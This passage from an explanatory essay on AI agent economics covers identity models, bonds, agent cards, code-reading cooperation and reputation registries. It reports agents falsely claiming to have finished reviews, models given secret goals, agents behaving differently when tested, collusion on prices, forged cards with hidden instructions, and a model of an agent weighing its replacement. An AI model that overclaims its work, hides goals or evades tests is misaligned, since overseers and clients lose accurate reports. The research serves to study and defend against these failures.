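They give an agent a set of things that it identifies with, which always includes the agent itself. Each thing o in the set has a distance d(o) from the agent, and the agent's distance from itself is zero. A number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 controls how fast identification fades with distance. The agent's utility is the average of all the payoffs, with each payoff π(o) weighted by γ to the power of the distance:

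u = Σ γ^d(o) π(o) / Σ γ^d(o)

Suppose γ is 0.5 and the billing agent identifies with another copy at distance 1 and with its client at distance 2. The weights are 1 for itself, 0.5 for the copy and 0.25 for the client. If the agent gets $4, the copy $2 and the client $8, the agent's utility is (4 + 1 + 2) / 1.75 = 4. When γ is 0, only its own payoff counts. When γ is 1, everything in the set counts equally, however distant.

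The formula shows how the boundary affects self-preservation. Suppose the present version of the agent would earn $10 by staying on for another day, while its replacement would earn $30. The present version prefers to hand over the job if it gives its replacement a weight of more than one third. With γ at 0.5, it hands over to a replacement at distance 1 but keeps the job if the distance is 2, even though the job and the replacement's skill are the same in both cases.

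Srinivasa and Deshmukh apply the formula to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 6 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other player gets nothing. A player who cares only about its own payoff does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Now let the player also identify with the other at distance 1:

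| The other player | Utility of cooperating | Utility of defecting | Cooperating is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | 10γ / (1 + γ) | 1 | γ > 1/9 |
| Cooperates | 6 | 10 / (1 + γ) | γ > 2/3 |
| Chooses at random | (3 + 8γ) / (1 + γ) | (5.5 + 0.5γ) / (1 + γ) | γ > 1/3 |

At γ = 1/3, a player gives three quarters of the weight to its own payoff and one quarter to the other player's. Srinivasa and Deshmukh give only the last threshold, because they treat all four outcomes as equally likely. But a player that identifies with the other has no reason to choose by tossing a coin, and an opponent that understood the formula wouldn't expect it to.

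When γ is below 1/9, defecting is always better, and when it is above 2/3, cooperating is always better. Between these values, the best choice is the opposite of the other player's, so the agent exploits cooperators and gives way to defectors. At γ = 1/2, for example, defecting against a cooperator is worth 6.67 and cooperating is worth 6. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3.33 and defecting is worth 1, because giving up a payoff of 1 raises the other player's payoff by 9.

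If two such agents both assume that the other chooses at random, they both cooperate and get 6 each. Once one of them notices that the other always cooperates, it does better by defecting. In the stable outcomes, either one agent defects while the other keeps cooperating, or each cooperates with a probability of 7/9. When identification is below 1/3, the same assumption makes both defect, although each would prefer to cooperate if it knew that the other was going to defect. Identification can therefore be relied on to produce cooperation in a single game only when it is above 2/3.

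### Dividing a fixed sum

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a favourable case for the elastic self, because cooperation adds more to the other player's payoff than it takes from the cooperator's own. In *Modelling the Dynamics of Identity and Fairness in Ultimatum Game*, Chhabra, Deshmukh and colleagues (2024) applied the elastic self to a game where a generous offer does not increase the sum being divided. An allocator proposes how to divide a sum of money, and a recipient accepts or rejects the proposal. If the recipient rejects it, neither gets anything. Among human players, the most common offer is about half, and recipients reject offers of 20% or less about half the time.

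Agents with elastic selves behave much worse. If the allocator gives the recipient's payoff half the weight of its own, every dollar it gives away costs it a dollar and returns only 50 cents. It therefore keeps everything unless it weights both payoffs equally. The recipient accepts because rejecting would give both of them nothing. Identifying with the allocator also makes the recipient more content with a bad deal, since it counts part of the allocator's gain as its own.

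Chhabra and colleagues fixed this by giving agents a fairness threshold. An agent treats any share below the threshold as a loss, whether the share is its own or the other player's, and losses weigh more than gains of the same size. With a threshold of 0.5, an allocator at distance zero from the recipient proposes an even split, and it keeps more as the distance grows. With a threshold of 0.7, most deals fail, even between agents that identify strongly with each other. They found this unrealistic, since a person wouldn't normally insist on 70% of the food at a family meal. In a second version, the threshold is 1 − γ^d, which falls as the distance d shrinks, so close recipients accept almost any split.

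The fairness therefore comes from the threshold rather than the elastic self, and in the second version closeness reduces it. Identification can make an agent willing to accept a small loss so that someone else gains a lot, but it gives little guidance on how to divide a fixed amount.

### Identifying with values

An agent might also identify with something that can't receive a payoff, such as honesty. *An Identity Based Agent Model for AI Value Alignment* (Sama, Chhabra and colleagues, 2024) extended the formula to cover this. The team simulated 500 agents that repeatedly chose between a bus and a taxi and could identify with four values: frugalism, idealism, individualism and pragmatism. The team defined each value as a weighted mix of things an agent could measure. Idealism put 70% of its weight on carbon emissions and 10% each on cost, time and crowding, while frugalism put 60% on cost.

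After every ten trips, each agent came to identify more with the values that its trips had served well and less with the others. Once the population settled, agents identified most with idealism, yet 66.5% of them took the taxi, which at average occupancy emits about 13 grams of carbon per passenger-kilometre, compared with about 5 for the bus. Frugalism and individualism predicted an agent's choice better than idealism did, because taxi and bus riders differed a lot in those two values but hardly at all in idealism.

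The result comes from the weights the team chose, so it is not evidence about people. It is still a reason to be careful with self-descriptions, because if one of these agents truthfully named the value closest to its sense of self, a listener would probably guess wrong about how it travels. When the team also added a reward for making the same choice as one's neighbours, the population became more uniform, and agents came to identify with the values that suited the popular choice.

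### Whether this is altruism under another name

Srinivasa and Deshmukh distinguish an elastic self from altruism, the economists' term for giving weight to other people's payoffs. They argue that an altruist would be happy to cooperate with a defector, since this gives the other player the most, whereas an agent with an elastic self also considers its own interests. They add that neglecting one's own interests can harm others, as when a surgeon gives up sleep to treat more patients and so puts them at risk.

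Neither point succeeds. The reply assumes that an altruist cares only about others, but most altruists also care about themselves. An altruist who values each dollar of its own at 1 and each dollar of the other player's at γ will make exactly the same choices as the agent with an elastic self, because dividing the value of both options by 1 + γ doesn't change which is larger. And a surgeon who cared about the patients and thought clearly would go to bed. Deshmukh and Srinivasa (2022) themselves note in *Computational Transcendence* that others call the case where γ is 1 "rational altruism".

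The division does matter if the agent can choose whom to identify with. Suppose it has cooperated with a defector and received nothing. Its utility is 0 when γ is 0 and 5 when γ is 1, because it then counts half of the defector's payoff of 10. An agent that adjusted γ to raise its own utility would identify with whoever was exploiting it. It would also distance itself from anyone worse off, because their payoffs would lower its average. An altruist who adds other people's payoffs to its own has no such reason to distance itself from people who are worse off.

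The model also leaves out much of what people mean by a self. A mother may care about her son's debts as much as her own, but she still knows who took out each loan. The formula would give both debts the same weight and miss that difference. Similarly, identifying fully with its replacement doesn't give an agent memories of what the replacement did or the power to make promises for it. The elastic self is best understood as a model of altruism in which concern fades with distance. It is useful for describing how much an agent cares about its copies, but it doesn't determine which of them is the agent itself.

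### Who sets gamma

A designer who controls all the agents can require a minimum value of γ, as Deshmukh and Srinivasa suggest. They also let agents find their own value in a simulated network of 100 agents that forward one another's messages. The sender gains 10 if its message is delivered and loses 10 if it is dropped, while the agent that forwards it loses about 1. Forwarding is therefore worthwhile for an agent that gives the sender's payoff a weight of only 1/20. Agents raised γ faster when they had received more from others than they had given. On average, γ settled at about 0.6 when it started low, and higher when it started high.

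This doesn't show that identifying with others is in an agent's interest. Under the published rule, every adjustment raises γ, even for an agent that has only ever given, and bad treatment can only slow the rise. Deshmukh and Srinivasa also report that their agents did better than agents that copied their neighbours' forwarding rate and dropped about half of all messages. But the copying agents started with random rates that averaged about a half, so copying was almost bound to keep them near that average.

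They then tested whether selfish agents could exploit the rest, by making the best-connected 20% of the network selfish. The network still forwarded more messages than it dropped, but the selfish agents earned higher real payoffs because others forwarded their messages and they forwarded none in return. The cooperative agents had higher total utility only because it included their share of other agents' gains. The cooperative agents increased their distance from the selfish ones, but this had little effect on what the selfish agents earned. This is probably because, with γ at 0.8, the distance would have to grow from 1 to more than 13 before the weight fell below 1/20 and forwarding stopped being worthwhile.

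As the share of selfish agents grew, payoffs fell for both kinds. Deshmukh and Srinivasa see this as a disincentive for selfish agents to multiply. The group does have a reason to limit selfishness, but an individual agent that becomes selfish keeps everything it saves and bears only a small part of the damage. If operators copy whichever agents earn the most, selfishness should spread.

Agents that work for different firms also have no common designer. Suppose two firms each choose γ for an agent that will play the Prisoner's Dilemma on the firm's behalf. Each firm can set γ to 1, which makes its agent cooperate, or to 0, which makes it defect. The firms get 6 each if both choose 1, and 1 each if both choose 0. If they choose differently, the firm that chose 0 gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Each firm does better by choosing 0 whatever the other chooses, so the firms face the same dilemma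 that the elastic self was supposed to remove.

A firm may have good reason to refuse anyway. The billing firm wouldn't want an agent that negotiates with suppliers to count the suppliers' profits as its own. Announcing that an agent's γ is 1 wouldn't help either, because it tells everyone else that they can safely defect. An agent could protect itself by identifying only with agents that identify with it in return, but each would then need a way to check whether the other's account of itself was true.

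## When others can believe what an agent says about itself

Suppose the billing agent tells the firm that it completes 90% of jobs like this one, and the claim is false. The agent may not know its own success rate, or it may know the rate and have a reason to overstate it. If it doesn't know, rewarding honesty won't help, because the agent already believes what it says. It needs better information, such as a record of its results. If it is knowingly overstating the rate, the firm has to give it a reason to tell the truth, or find evidence that doesn't come from the agent.

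### Cheap talk

Suppose the firm pays an agent $20 for a job whatever the result, and working costs the agent nothing. Half of the agents are strong and complete 90% of jobs, and the other half are weak and complete 30%. Each agent knows which it is, but the firm doesn't, so it asks each one for its success rate. A strong agent answers 90%. A weak agent would lose the job if it answered 30%, and there is no penalty for lying, so it also answers 90%. The firm learns nothing from the answers and still expects a 60% success rate.

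If a finished job is worth $30 to the firm, hiring an agent at random brings in $18 on average. That is less than the fee, so the firm hires nobody. It would hire a strong agent, whose work is worth $27 on average, but it can't tell which agents are strong.

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't check it directly. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's standard 1982 model, how much the listener can learn depends on how closely the speaker's interests match the listener's. The agents in the example want the job whatever their ability, so the firm learns nothing from their answers. But suppose the firm pays only for success and asks an agent which of two equally valuable batches of records it would rather convert. Both sides want the agent to take the batch it is more likely to finish, so the firm can believe the answer even though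 it is still cheap talk.

### Putting money behind the claim

The firm can also ask for a bond, which is money that the agent puts up in advance and loses if it fails. With a bond of B dollars and a success rate of p, the agent's expected profit is

20 − (1 − p)B

A weak agent's expected profit is 20 − 0.7B, which is negative if the bond is above about $28.60. A strong agent's is 20 − 0.1B, which is positive if the bond is below $200. Any bond between these amounts separates the two, and the firm doesn't have to believe anything the agents tell it. At $50, for example, a strong agent expects to make $15 and a weak one expects to lose $15.

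However, an agent can only use the success rate it believes it has. The table shows what happens with a $50 bond that the firm keeps if the agent fails.

| Real success rate | Rate the agent believes | Decision | Agent's average profit | Firm's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | Accepts | $15 | $12 |
| 90% | 30% | Declines | $0 | $0 |
| 30% | 30% | Declines | $0 | $0 |
| 30% | 90% | Accepts | −$15 | $24 |

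A bond therefore screens agents by their beliefs about their ability, which reflect their actual ability only if they are accurate. Gemini 3 Pro, which forecast 99% success on a set of software tasks but completed only 22%, would have accepted any bond below $2,000.

In the last row, the firm makes twice as much from a deluded agent as from a competent one, because it collects the deluded agent's bond 70% of the time. The firm therefore has no reason to correct the agent's mistake unless failure does other damage. If each failure also destroyed records worth $100, the firm would lose $46 on average by hiring the deluded agent and make $2 by hiring the competent one.

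A larger bond can still separate weak agents from strong ones when agents are overconfident, as long as the weak ones are less confident than the strong ones. Suppose weak agents believe they complete 80% of jobs. They will accept any bond below $100, so a bond of $150 keeps them out, and strong agents still accept it. The firm has to know roughly how overconfident the agents are. If both kinds believe they have the same completion rate, no bond will separate them.

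The parties also need to agree on what counts as failure, since a firm that keeps the bond after a failure gains by rejecting good work. Having a third party hold the bond and judge the result would help, at some cost.

### What an agent card verifies

Many agents already publish self-descriptions in a standard form. The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, is an open standard for agents from different companies to delegate work to one another. Google released it in April 2025, and Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reports that more than 150 organisations support it. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines an agent card as a document published by the server that offers the agent. In practice, this means that whoever runs the agent controls its description. A card includes:

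- the agent's name, description and version, and the organisation that provides it;
- the addresses where other programs can reach it, and how they must identify themselves;
- its capabilities, meaning technical features such as sending updates while it works;
- its skills, each with a name, a description, tags, sample requests, and the formats it accepts and produces.

The billing agent's card might list a skill called "convert old billing records" with the sample request "Move our 2019 invoices into the new system." According to the A2A Project's *agent discovery* page, a client's agent reads the card to decide whether the other agent suits a task.

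The client can quickly check a card's claims about technical features, for example by asking for the live updates it offers and seeing whether they arrive. Claims about skills are much harder to check. Google Cloud's reference describes a skill as a set of actions "the agent is highly likely to succeed at", but the standard fields don't include a success rate or a test result. Ghumare thinks the sample requests are closer to product copy than to documentation. Without other evidence, the client has little reason to trust the skills section, because an agent that lacked the skills could list them just as easily.

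Even an honest skill entry can be hard to interpret, because A2A doesn't define what having a skill means. If an agent lists "convert old billing records", for example, it's unclear whether it is promising that no record will go missing. Dignum and Dignum (2025) point out in *Agentifying Agentic AI* that earlier software agent research produced formal languages, such as KQML and FIPA-ACL, which defined the meanings of requests, commitments and promises. Most agents built on language models use ordinary language instead, which is more flexible but lacks these definitions, so the firm and the other side have to agree on what would make a claim false before the firm can check it.

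An attacker can also forge a card by copying a trusted agent's card and changing only the address, so that clients send their work to the attacker. A card's descriptions can contain hidden instructions to the language model that reads them. To guard against tampering, a publisher can sign its card. A program puts the card's text into a fixed format and then computes a signature from the text and a secret key. The client checks the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if anybody has changed the text.

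Ghumare stresses that signing the card protects its integrity but doesn't settle whether the client should trust whoever holds the key. Signing also doesn't show whether the agent has the skills listed, because a weak agent's operator can sign a claim of 90% as easily as a strong agent's can.

### Testing the agent and proving which software is running

A firm that trusts neither the agent's honesty nor its self-knowledge can have someone else test it. Suppose a tester gives the agent five jobs with known answers and passes it if it completes at least four. A strong agent from the example passes about 92% of the time and a weak one about 3%. The agent's beliefs don't affect the result, so the test also catches the deluded agent that accepted the $50 bond. Smaller differences take many more jobs to detect. Telling a 90% agent from an 85% one about as reliably takes several hundred.

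The test jobs may be easier than the firm's own, and a tester paid by the agent's operator has a reason to be lenient. The agent might also recognise the test and take more care than usual. Even if the test is perfect, the operator can later switch to a cheaper model and keep the agent's name.

Remote attestation, a form of cryptographic proof, can detect such a switch:

1. When the software starts, a secure processor computes a hash of it, which is a short code that in practice changes if any part of the software changes.
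2. The processor signs the hash with a secret key that the operator can't read.
3. The client checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the version the tester examined.

The client still has to trust the processor's manufacturer, and the proof covers only what went into the hash. If that was just the weights, the operator could change the agent's instructions or remove a tool without the client noticing, and either change could lower the agent's performance from 90% to 30%. An agent that writes notes to itself also changes its later behaviour without changing the hashed software.

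Attestation identifies exactly which program is running, but it isn't evidence of ability because the client still can't tell what the program will do. It is mainly useful for confirming that the copy doing the work runs the same program that was tested. Without that confirmation, the test result may describe a different agent. A self-description is less useful than either a test or attestation, but it takes almost no effort to produce and can cover things nobody has tested, such as a tool the operator installed this morning.

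### Agents that read each other's code

An agent that could read another's code might be able to verify the other's promise before acting on it. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's code before choosing an action. He called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

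In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before, two selfish players who can't read each other's code both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 6 each by cooperating. Now let both players submit this program:

*If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The program can get its own text as a quine does. When two copies meet, they cooperate and get 6 each. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ and the other player's program defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player has a reason to switch, so cooperation is an equilibrium of a game played only once. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) cites work on this program going back to 1984.

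The program is fragile because, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes, it defects against a copy of itself that differs only by a comment in the code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes agents that avoid this by reasoning about what the other program will do. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) examine one such program in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. It searches for a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects.

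When this program meets itself, each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. An argument from Löb's theorem shows that both cooperate. Let P be the statement that both copies cooperate. If P had a short enough proof, both copies would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. The programs can prove this implication about themselves, so by Löb's theorem P is provable. The full argument uses a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, and it works if the programs may search for long enough. The theorem that gives these two agents a sound reason to cooperate is the same one that led an agent to take the smaller bill in the five-and-ten problem.

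If the proof system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit the program, since it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. But the program doesn't guarantee cooperation. If one player submits a program that always defects, the other does best to defect too, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Cooperation between programs can also be bad for everyone else. For example, two agents bidding for the billing job could use the same method to agree on a high price.

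Hadfield and Koh (2025) suggest in *An Economy of AI Agents* that AI agents may be able to make commitments that people can't, by conditioning their behavior on each other's source code. They also point out that a language model has hundreds of billions of parameters and that how it works is still largely mysterious. An agent could read all of another agent's weights and still have no known way to prove that the other agent will cooperate.

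Checking for identical text is easier, since two agents could compare their weights. But agents with the same weights can behave differently under different instructions, and many models choose their words partly at random. The agents would have to compare everything that affects the choice, including instructions their operators may want to keep secret. Agents from two firms that use different models would never match. An agent could also run a copy of the other to see what it does, but the run may never finish if the other agent is doing the same.

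Agents rarely have this kind of access. A2A is designed for agents that won't see each other's plans, memory or tools. Duclaux and colleagues therefore also study programs that receive only partial information about their opponents. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium. This suggests that partial disclosure could help, but the programs were far simpler than a language model.

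### Whether agents admit what they left undone

An agent's report after the job should be easier to trust than its forecast, because the agent can look back at what it did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12 recent models in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked the agents to review sets of files, such as a billing service's code, and to report how they had scoped the review. The files were small enough for each model to take in all at once. The team compared each report with the record of what the agent had opened. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file, so an agent could pass without reading much.

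The agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. The agent claimed to have covered everything in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%, and admitted it in only about a fifth. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file.

The models misled in different ways. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate of misleading reports on incomplete reviews, at 59%, and all of these made explicit false claims. Grok-4.6 made such claims for only 10% of its incomplete reviews, but for 66% it did not mention that the review was incomplete. A client who looked only for false statements would therefore think Grok's reports were much more honest than they were.

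An agent may produce reports like these by writing what a finished review usually sounds like, without consulting the record of opened files, much as a model described reading its elephant poem aloud. Lack of information doesn't explain the reports well, because that record was in front of the agent. The reports also don't show that the agents meant to deceive.

Payment could make the problem worse. Suppose the billing agent has posted the $50 bond and failed, and the firm inspects only a quarter of the jobs that agents report as finished. Admitting the failure costs the agent $50, while claiming success costs it $12.50 on average. A weak agent that plans to hide its failures can therefore expect to make $11.25 per job and will accept a bond meant to keep it out. To prevent this, the firm could still charge $50 for an admitted failure but more than $200 for a concealed one that an inspection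 finds.

Changing the instructions can also greatly reduce false reports. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) gave six models tasks in which a tool had visibly failed. Human annotators judged 3,600 responses and found false claims of success in 22.8% of those written under ordinary instructions. The rate fell to 9.3% when the instructions asked for transparency, and to 0.8% with a structured reporting policy called an evidence contract. The models still gave useful responses at a high rate. This suggests that many false reports come from how the operator asks for the report, which is easy to change. Changing the instructions may work less well on long jobs, where the agent has to notice for itself what it missed.

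### Training models to admit errors and hidden goals

Developers can also train a model to report honestly regardless of its instructions. If the reward depends on whether a grader thinks the task succeeded, a model that admits failure loses reward, so training may teach it to hide failures. To avoid this, developers can score the report separately, so that an honest admission is rewarded and can't lower the task score. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, cite work by Joglekar and colleagues (2025) as evidence that rewarding reports directly can work. They add that developers need to know in advance which behaviour they want and be able to score it reliably. Reward also can't restore an admission that the model has completely stopped making, because there is nothing to reinforce.

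In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on examples instead of using rewards. They wrote 385 school-level questions and made two short conversations from each. The model answers correctly in one and incorrectly in the other, and in both it replies honestly when the user asks whether its answer was true. The 770 conversations contained nothing about goals or secrets.

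The researchers then gave the model a user's task, along with secret instructions to do something else and keep it confidential. In one case, the user wanted flights for a group of conference visitors, and the secret goal was to book only American Airlines even though it cost far more. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective. They scored its answers using F1, which is 1 if the model admits to a hidden goal every time it has one and never when it has none. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden goal and scored 0, while the fine-tuned version scored 0.98.

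The confessions were often incomplete. On one of the four tasks the fine-tuned model revealed every detail of the secret goal, but on the hardest it revealed only 28% of them. It confessed less reliably when the questions were about harm, and it denied more often when the team began with open questions instead of multiple choice. When the team supplied an innocent goal to confess to instead, the model revealed as much as before on three of the four tasks. The training made questioning more useful, but it didn't make the model any less likely to carry out the secret instructions.

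The secret goal was written in the model's instructions, so the model could report it by reading them. The experiment is good evidence that training can make a model more willing to disclose what it has been told, but it isn't evidence that the model would disclose a goal it picked up in training, which it might be unable to describe.

Later training can also change how often a model admits mistakes. Feng and colleagues took a small version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that already admitted many of its failures and trained it to solve arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. They repeated the training 20 times with different random seeds. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. In another test, the team changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects rounding, and the admission rate ranged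 from 19% to 85% across six groupings.

At least for this model, much of the difference came from whether it began the way it usually began an admission. Inserting the paragraph break that usually came before an admission in its earlier training made its admissions more consistent, while telling it that a checker had found its answer wrong did not. Ignorance therefore doesn't explain the difference well, and neither does a reason to lie, since the reports didn't affect the reward.

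The team reduced the variation by penalising the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on puzzles it got wrong. This cut the spread in admission rates by about half, but also reduced the number of puzzles solved. In a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, it also cut the share of failures that the model claimed as successes from 27% to 14%. These were small models solving puzzles, and smaller tests with the Gemma and Phi families didn't show the same large variation.

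If the result holds for commercial agents, two versions of the billing agent could convert records equally well but differ greatly in how often they admit to losing some. Their agent cards could list identical skills. The firm would have to test each new version's reports as well as its work.

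## Reputation when an agent can change or discard its identity

Testing every new version of an agent is expensive, so a client may prefer to check how the agent has treated other clients. Suppose the billing agent has worked under the name Heron for two years and has good reviews. The reviews help a new client predict how the next job will go. They also give whoever collects Heron's fees a reason to do the job properly, because cheating a client would drive later clients away. This deters cheating only if the lost business is worth more than the gain from cheating.

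Suppose an agent with an established name earns $10 a period and an agent with a new name earns $4. Each period counts 95% as much as the one before. An agent that cheats has to start again under a new name, and it earns $6 less each period until it has rebuilt its reputation. If that takes n periods, it forfeits

6 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95ⁿ⁻¹) = 120 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

| Periods needed to rebuild | Earnings forfeited | Enough to deter a gain of $50? |
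|---|---|---|
| 2 | $11.70 | No |
| 10 | $48.15 | No |
| 11 | $51.74 | Yes |
| 20 | $76.98 | Yes |

When rebuilding takes two periods, the agent can also cheat again as soon as its reputation recovers. Repeating this cycle forever is worth about $593, compared with $200 for honest work.

The agent must also give weight to its later earnings. If each period counted only half as much as the one before, perhaps because the operator was likely to shut the agent down soon, the agent would lose only $12 by cheating, even if rebuilding its reputation took 20 periods.

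### Cheap pseudonyms

In the example, a new name is costly because clients pay newcomers less. This seems unfair to honest newcomers, but *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows that a market with free names can't do much better.

In their model, a large group of players pair off at random each period to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get nothing. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. After each period, a fraction α of the players leave and the same number of newcomers arrive. Everyone can see the past moves made under each name, but a player can take a new name for free.

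If players had to keep their names, they could punish anyone who had broken the rules in the previous period and cooperate with everyone else, so nobody would gain by cheating. If players can change their names, a cheater can return as a newcomer and escape the punishment. The players could threaten to stop cooperating forever if anybody cheated, but then a single malicious player or accidental mistake would end all cooperation.

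A sturdier arrangement is for newcomers to pay dues. Newcomers cooperate with veterans, who defect against them with probability q. A veteran gains 1 by cheating a cooperative partner. If it then returns as a newcomer, its expected payoff in the next period is lower by q(2 − α), because it probably has to pay dues and can't collect any. It has a probability of 1 − α of still being in the game, so the dues deter cheating if

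q(1 − α)(2 − α) ≥ 1

If a tenth of the players leave each period (α = 0.1), veterans must defect against newcomers about 58% of the time. The average payoff per period is then 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95, compared with 1 under full cooperation.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does significantly better than one with dues for newcomers when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes. Veterans must always do better than newcomers, or cheats would come back as newcomers. Dues create this difference with the least overall loss, because the veteran gains part of what the newcomer loses, whereas neither player would benefit if both defected.

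The $4 fee in the example is a form of dues. If clients paid every newcomer $10, they would remove the reason to protect an old name. An entry fee could replace the dues, but Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee large enough to deter rich players may keep poor ones out. A newcomer could instead put up a bond, but somebody would have to judge whether the newcomer had misbehaved.

### How a good reputation can tempt an agent

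The agent in the example would gain $50 from cheating regardless of its reputation. In practice, clients entrust more to agents with better reputations, so those agents can steal more. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that must weigh this larger gain against the business it would lose by cheating.

Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe the agent's reputation. The level, F, measures how good its ratings are, and the maturity, M, measures how much evidence supports them. Together they determine v, the amount of business clients entrust to the agent. The numerical examples use v = √(FM), so an agent with perfect ratings from very few jobs gets little business.

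In each period the agent chooses between honest work and cheating, with these immediate payoffs:

honest work: fv − akv − c(q)

cheating: (θ − k)v − R

The agent's fee per dollar of business is f, and θ is the share of that dollar it could steal. The agent must deposit k for each dollar of business, and each dollar tied up in the deposit costs it an amount a per period. Its effort is now q, which costs c(q) and improves its later ratings. If it cheats, it loses the deposit, pays a reset cost R, and moves to a worse reputation. In the harshest version, it has to start again with almost no reputation.

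The model is easiest to follow when reputation changes very slowly and there is no deposit. In the main numerical examples, the agent can either steal 70 cents of each dollar or earn a 6-cent fee on that dollar every period. If each period counts 95% as much as the one before, the fees are worth $1.20 in total, so a better reputation gives the agent more reason to be honest. If each period counts 90% as much, the fees are worth only 60 cents, less than the agent could steal, so a better reputation makes cheating more attractive.

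With the reset cost used in those examples, the less patient agent stays honest until it has about 45% of the maximum possible business and then cheats, even though in this limiting case it can never rebuild its reputation. Clients who choose the agent with the best record would then pick one that is about to cheat them.

A modest deposit solves the problem here. Suppose the agent must deposit 10 cents for each dollar of business, and tying up the money costs 3% per period. For an agent with the maximum business, which is 1 in the model, honest work is now worth 0.57 and cheating about 0.555, so the agent stays honest.

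Deposits can also reduce effort. An agent works harder partly to improve its ratings and attract more business, but more business requires a larger deposit. Gatta and colleagues prove that, for an agent that always stays honest, raising the required deposit never increases effort and may lower it. They therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating. The effect is probably small in this example, because the deposit reduces what the agent earns on an extra dollar of business from 6 cents to 5.7. If tying up the deposit cost more than the fee, honest work would lose money and the deposit could encourage cheating, but Gatta and colleagues leave that case to later work.

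The reputation an agent has left after it cheats also matters. An agent that keeps its name and gets a bad rating still has its long history, so it may recover faster than one that has to start over. In the simulations, cheating was generally profitable in more situations when agents kept their names. That comparison assumes a new name is worth almost nothing, so it doesn't show that a market should welcome name changes. An agent that can choose whether to keep its name will take whichever option leaves it better off. To deter it from cheating, clients must remember what it did under its old name and also be slow to trust a new one.

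### What the ERC-8004 registries record

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed a public system for identifying and rating agents on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a shared ledger that many computers maintain together. The system has three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file containing its name, description and addresses.
- The reputation registry stores clients' ratings, with optional labels and a link to further details, such as proof of payment.
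- The validation registry is meant to record independent checks of an agent's work.

A later draft published by Ethereum acknowledges that somebody can still inflate an agent's rating by creating many false identities (a Sybil attack). It relies on other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust, and leaves the rules for taking validators' deposits to other protocols.

The system went live in January 2026. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the registrations and ratings on three blockchains up to May 13 and looked for groups of reviewers that seemed to be acting together.

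| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a working address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as part of a Sybil attack | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid ratings after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or destroying a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

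Some of the flagged reviewers may be honest, because the team inferred coordination from patterns of activity. This is hard to check from the ratings, since more than 98% of them include neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task, according to *AgentValve* (2026). On each blockchain, a single top rating would lift the median rated agent above a threshold of 90. The ratings also measure different things, since reviewers can use the same field for the share of jobs completed or for the time an agent was online.

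Independent checks would help, but Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed use of the validation registry on these blockchains. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) leaves that registry out because it contained too little to study.

An agent that can buy a good rating for a few cents can easily replace one it loses by cheating. Clients who know this should ignore ratings, but then honest agents can't earn more by having good ones.

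The owner of an agent's number can also sell it, and the ratings go with it, so a dishonest buyer could use them to attract clients. But being able to sell a name can also give its owner a reason to stay honest. Friedman and Resnick mention work by the economist Steven Tadelis on markets where sellers can privately sell their names when they leave. A seller who is about to leave would normally have no such reason, but in these markets protecting the name keeps its price up.

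### Whether a language-model agent can have a reputation

Better registries could reduce fake reviews, but Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that language-model agents are the wrong kind of thing to have a reputation. An operator can replace any part of an agent, its persona changes easily, its memory is separate from the model, and anyone with the files can copy it at almost no cost. They think these four features undermine eight conditions that reputation depends on.

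| What reputation requires | Why an agent may fail to provide it |
|---|---|
| The rated agent persists | The operator can change the model, instructions or tools and keep the name |
| Past behaviour predicts future behaviour | A new instruction can change the persona, which can also drift during a conversation |
| The same parties meet repeatedly | A different agent may be using the name next time |
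| The agent and the community remember | The weights don't change during use, and the operator can erase the agent's notes |
| Others can observe its conduct | The agent may behave well only when it seems to be under test |
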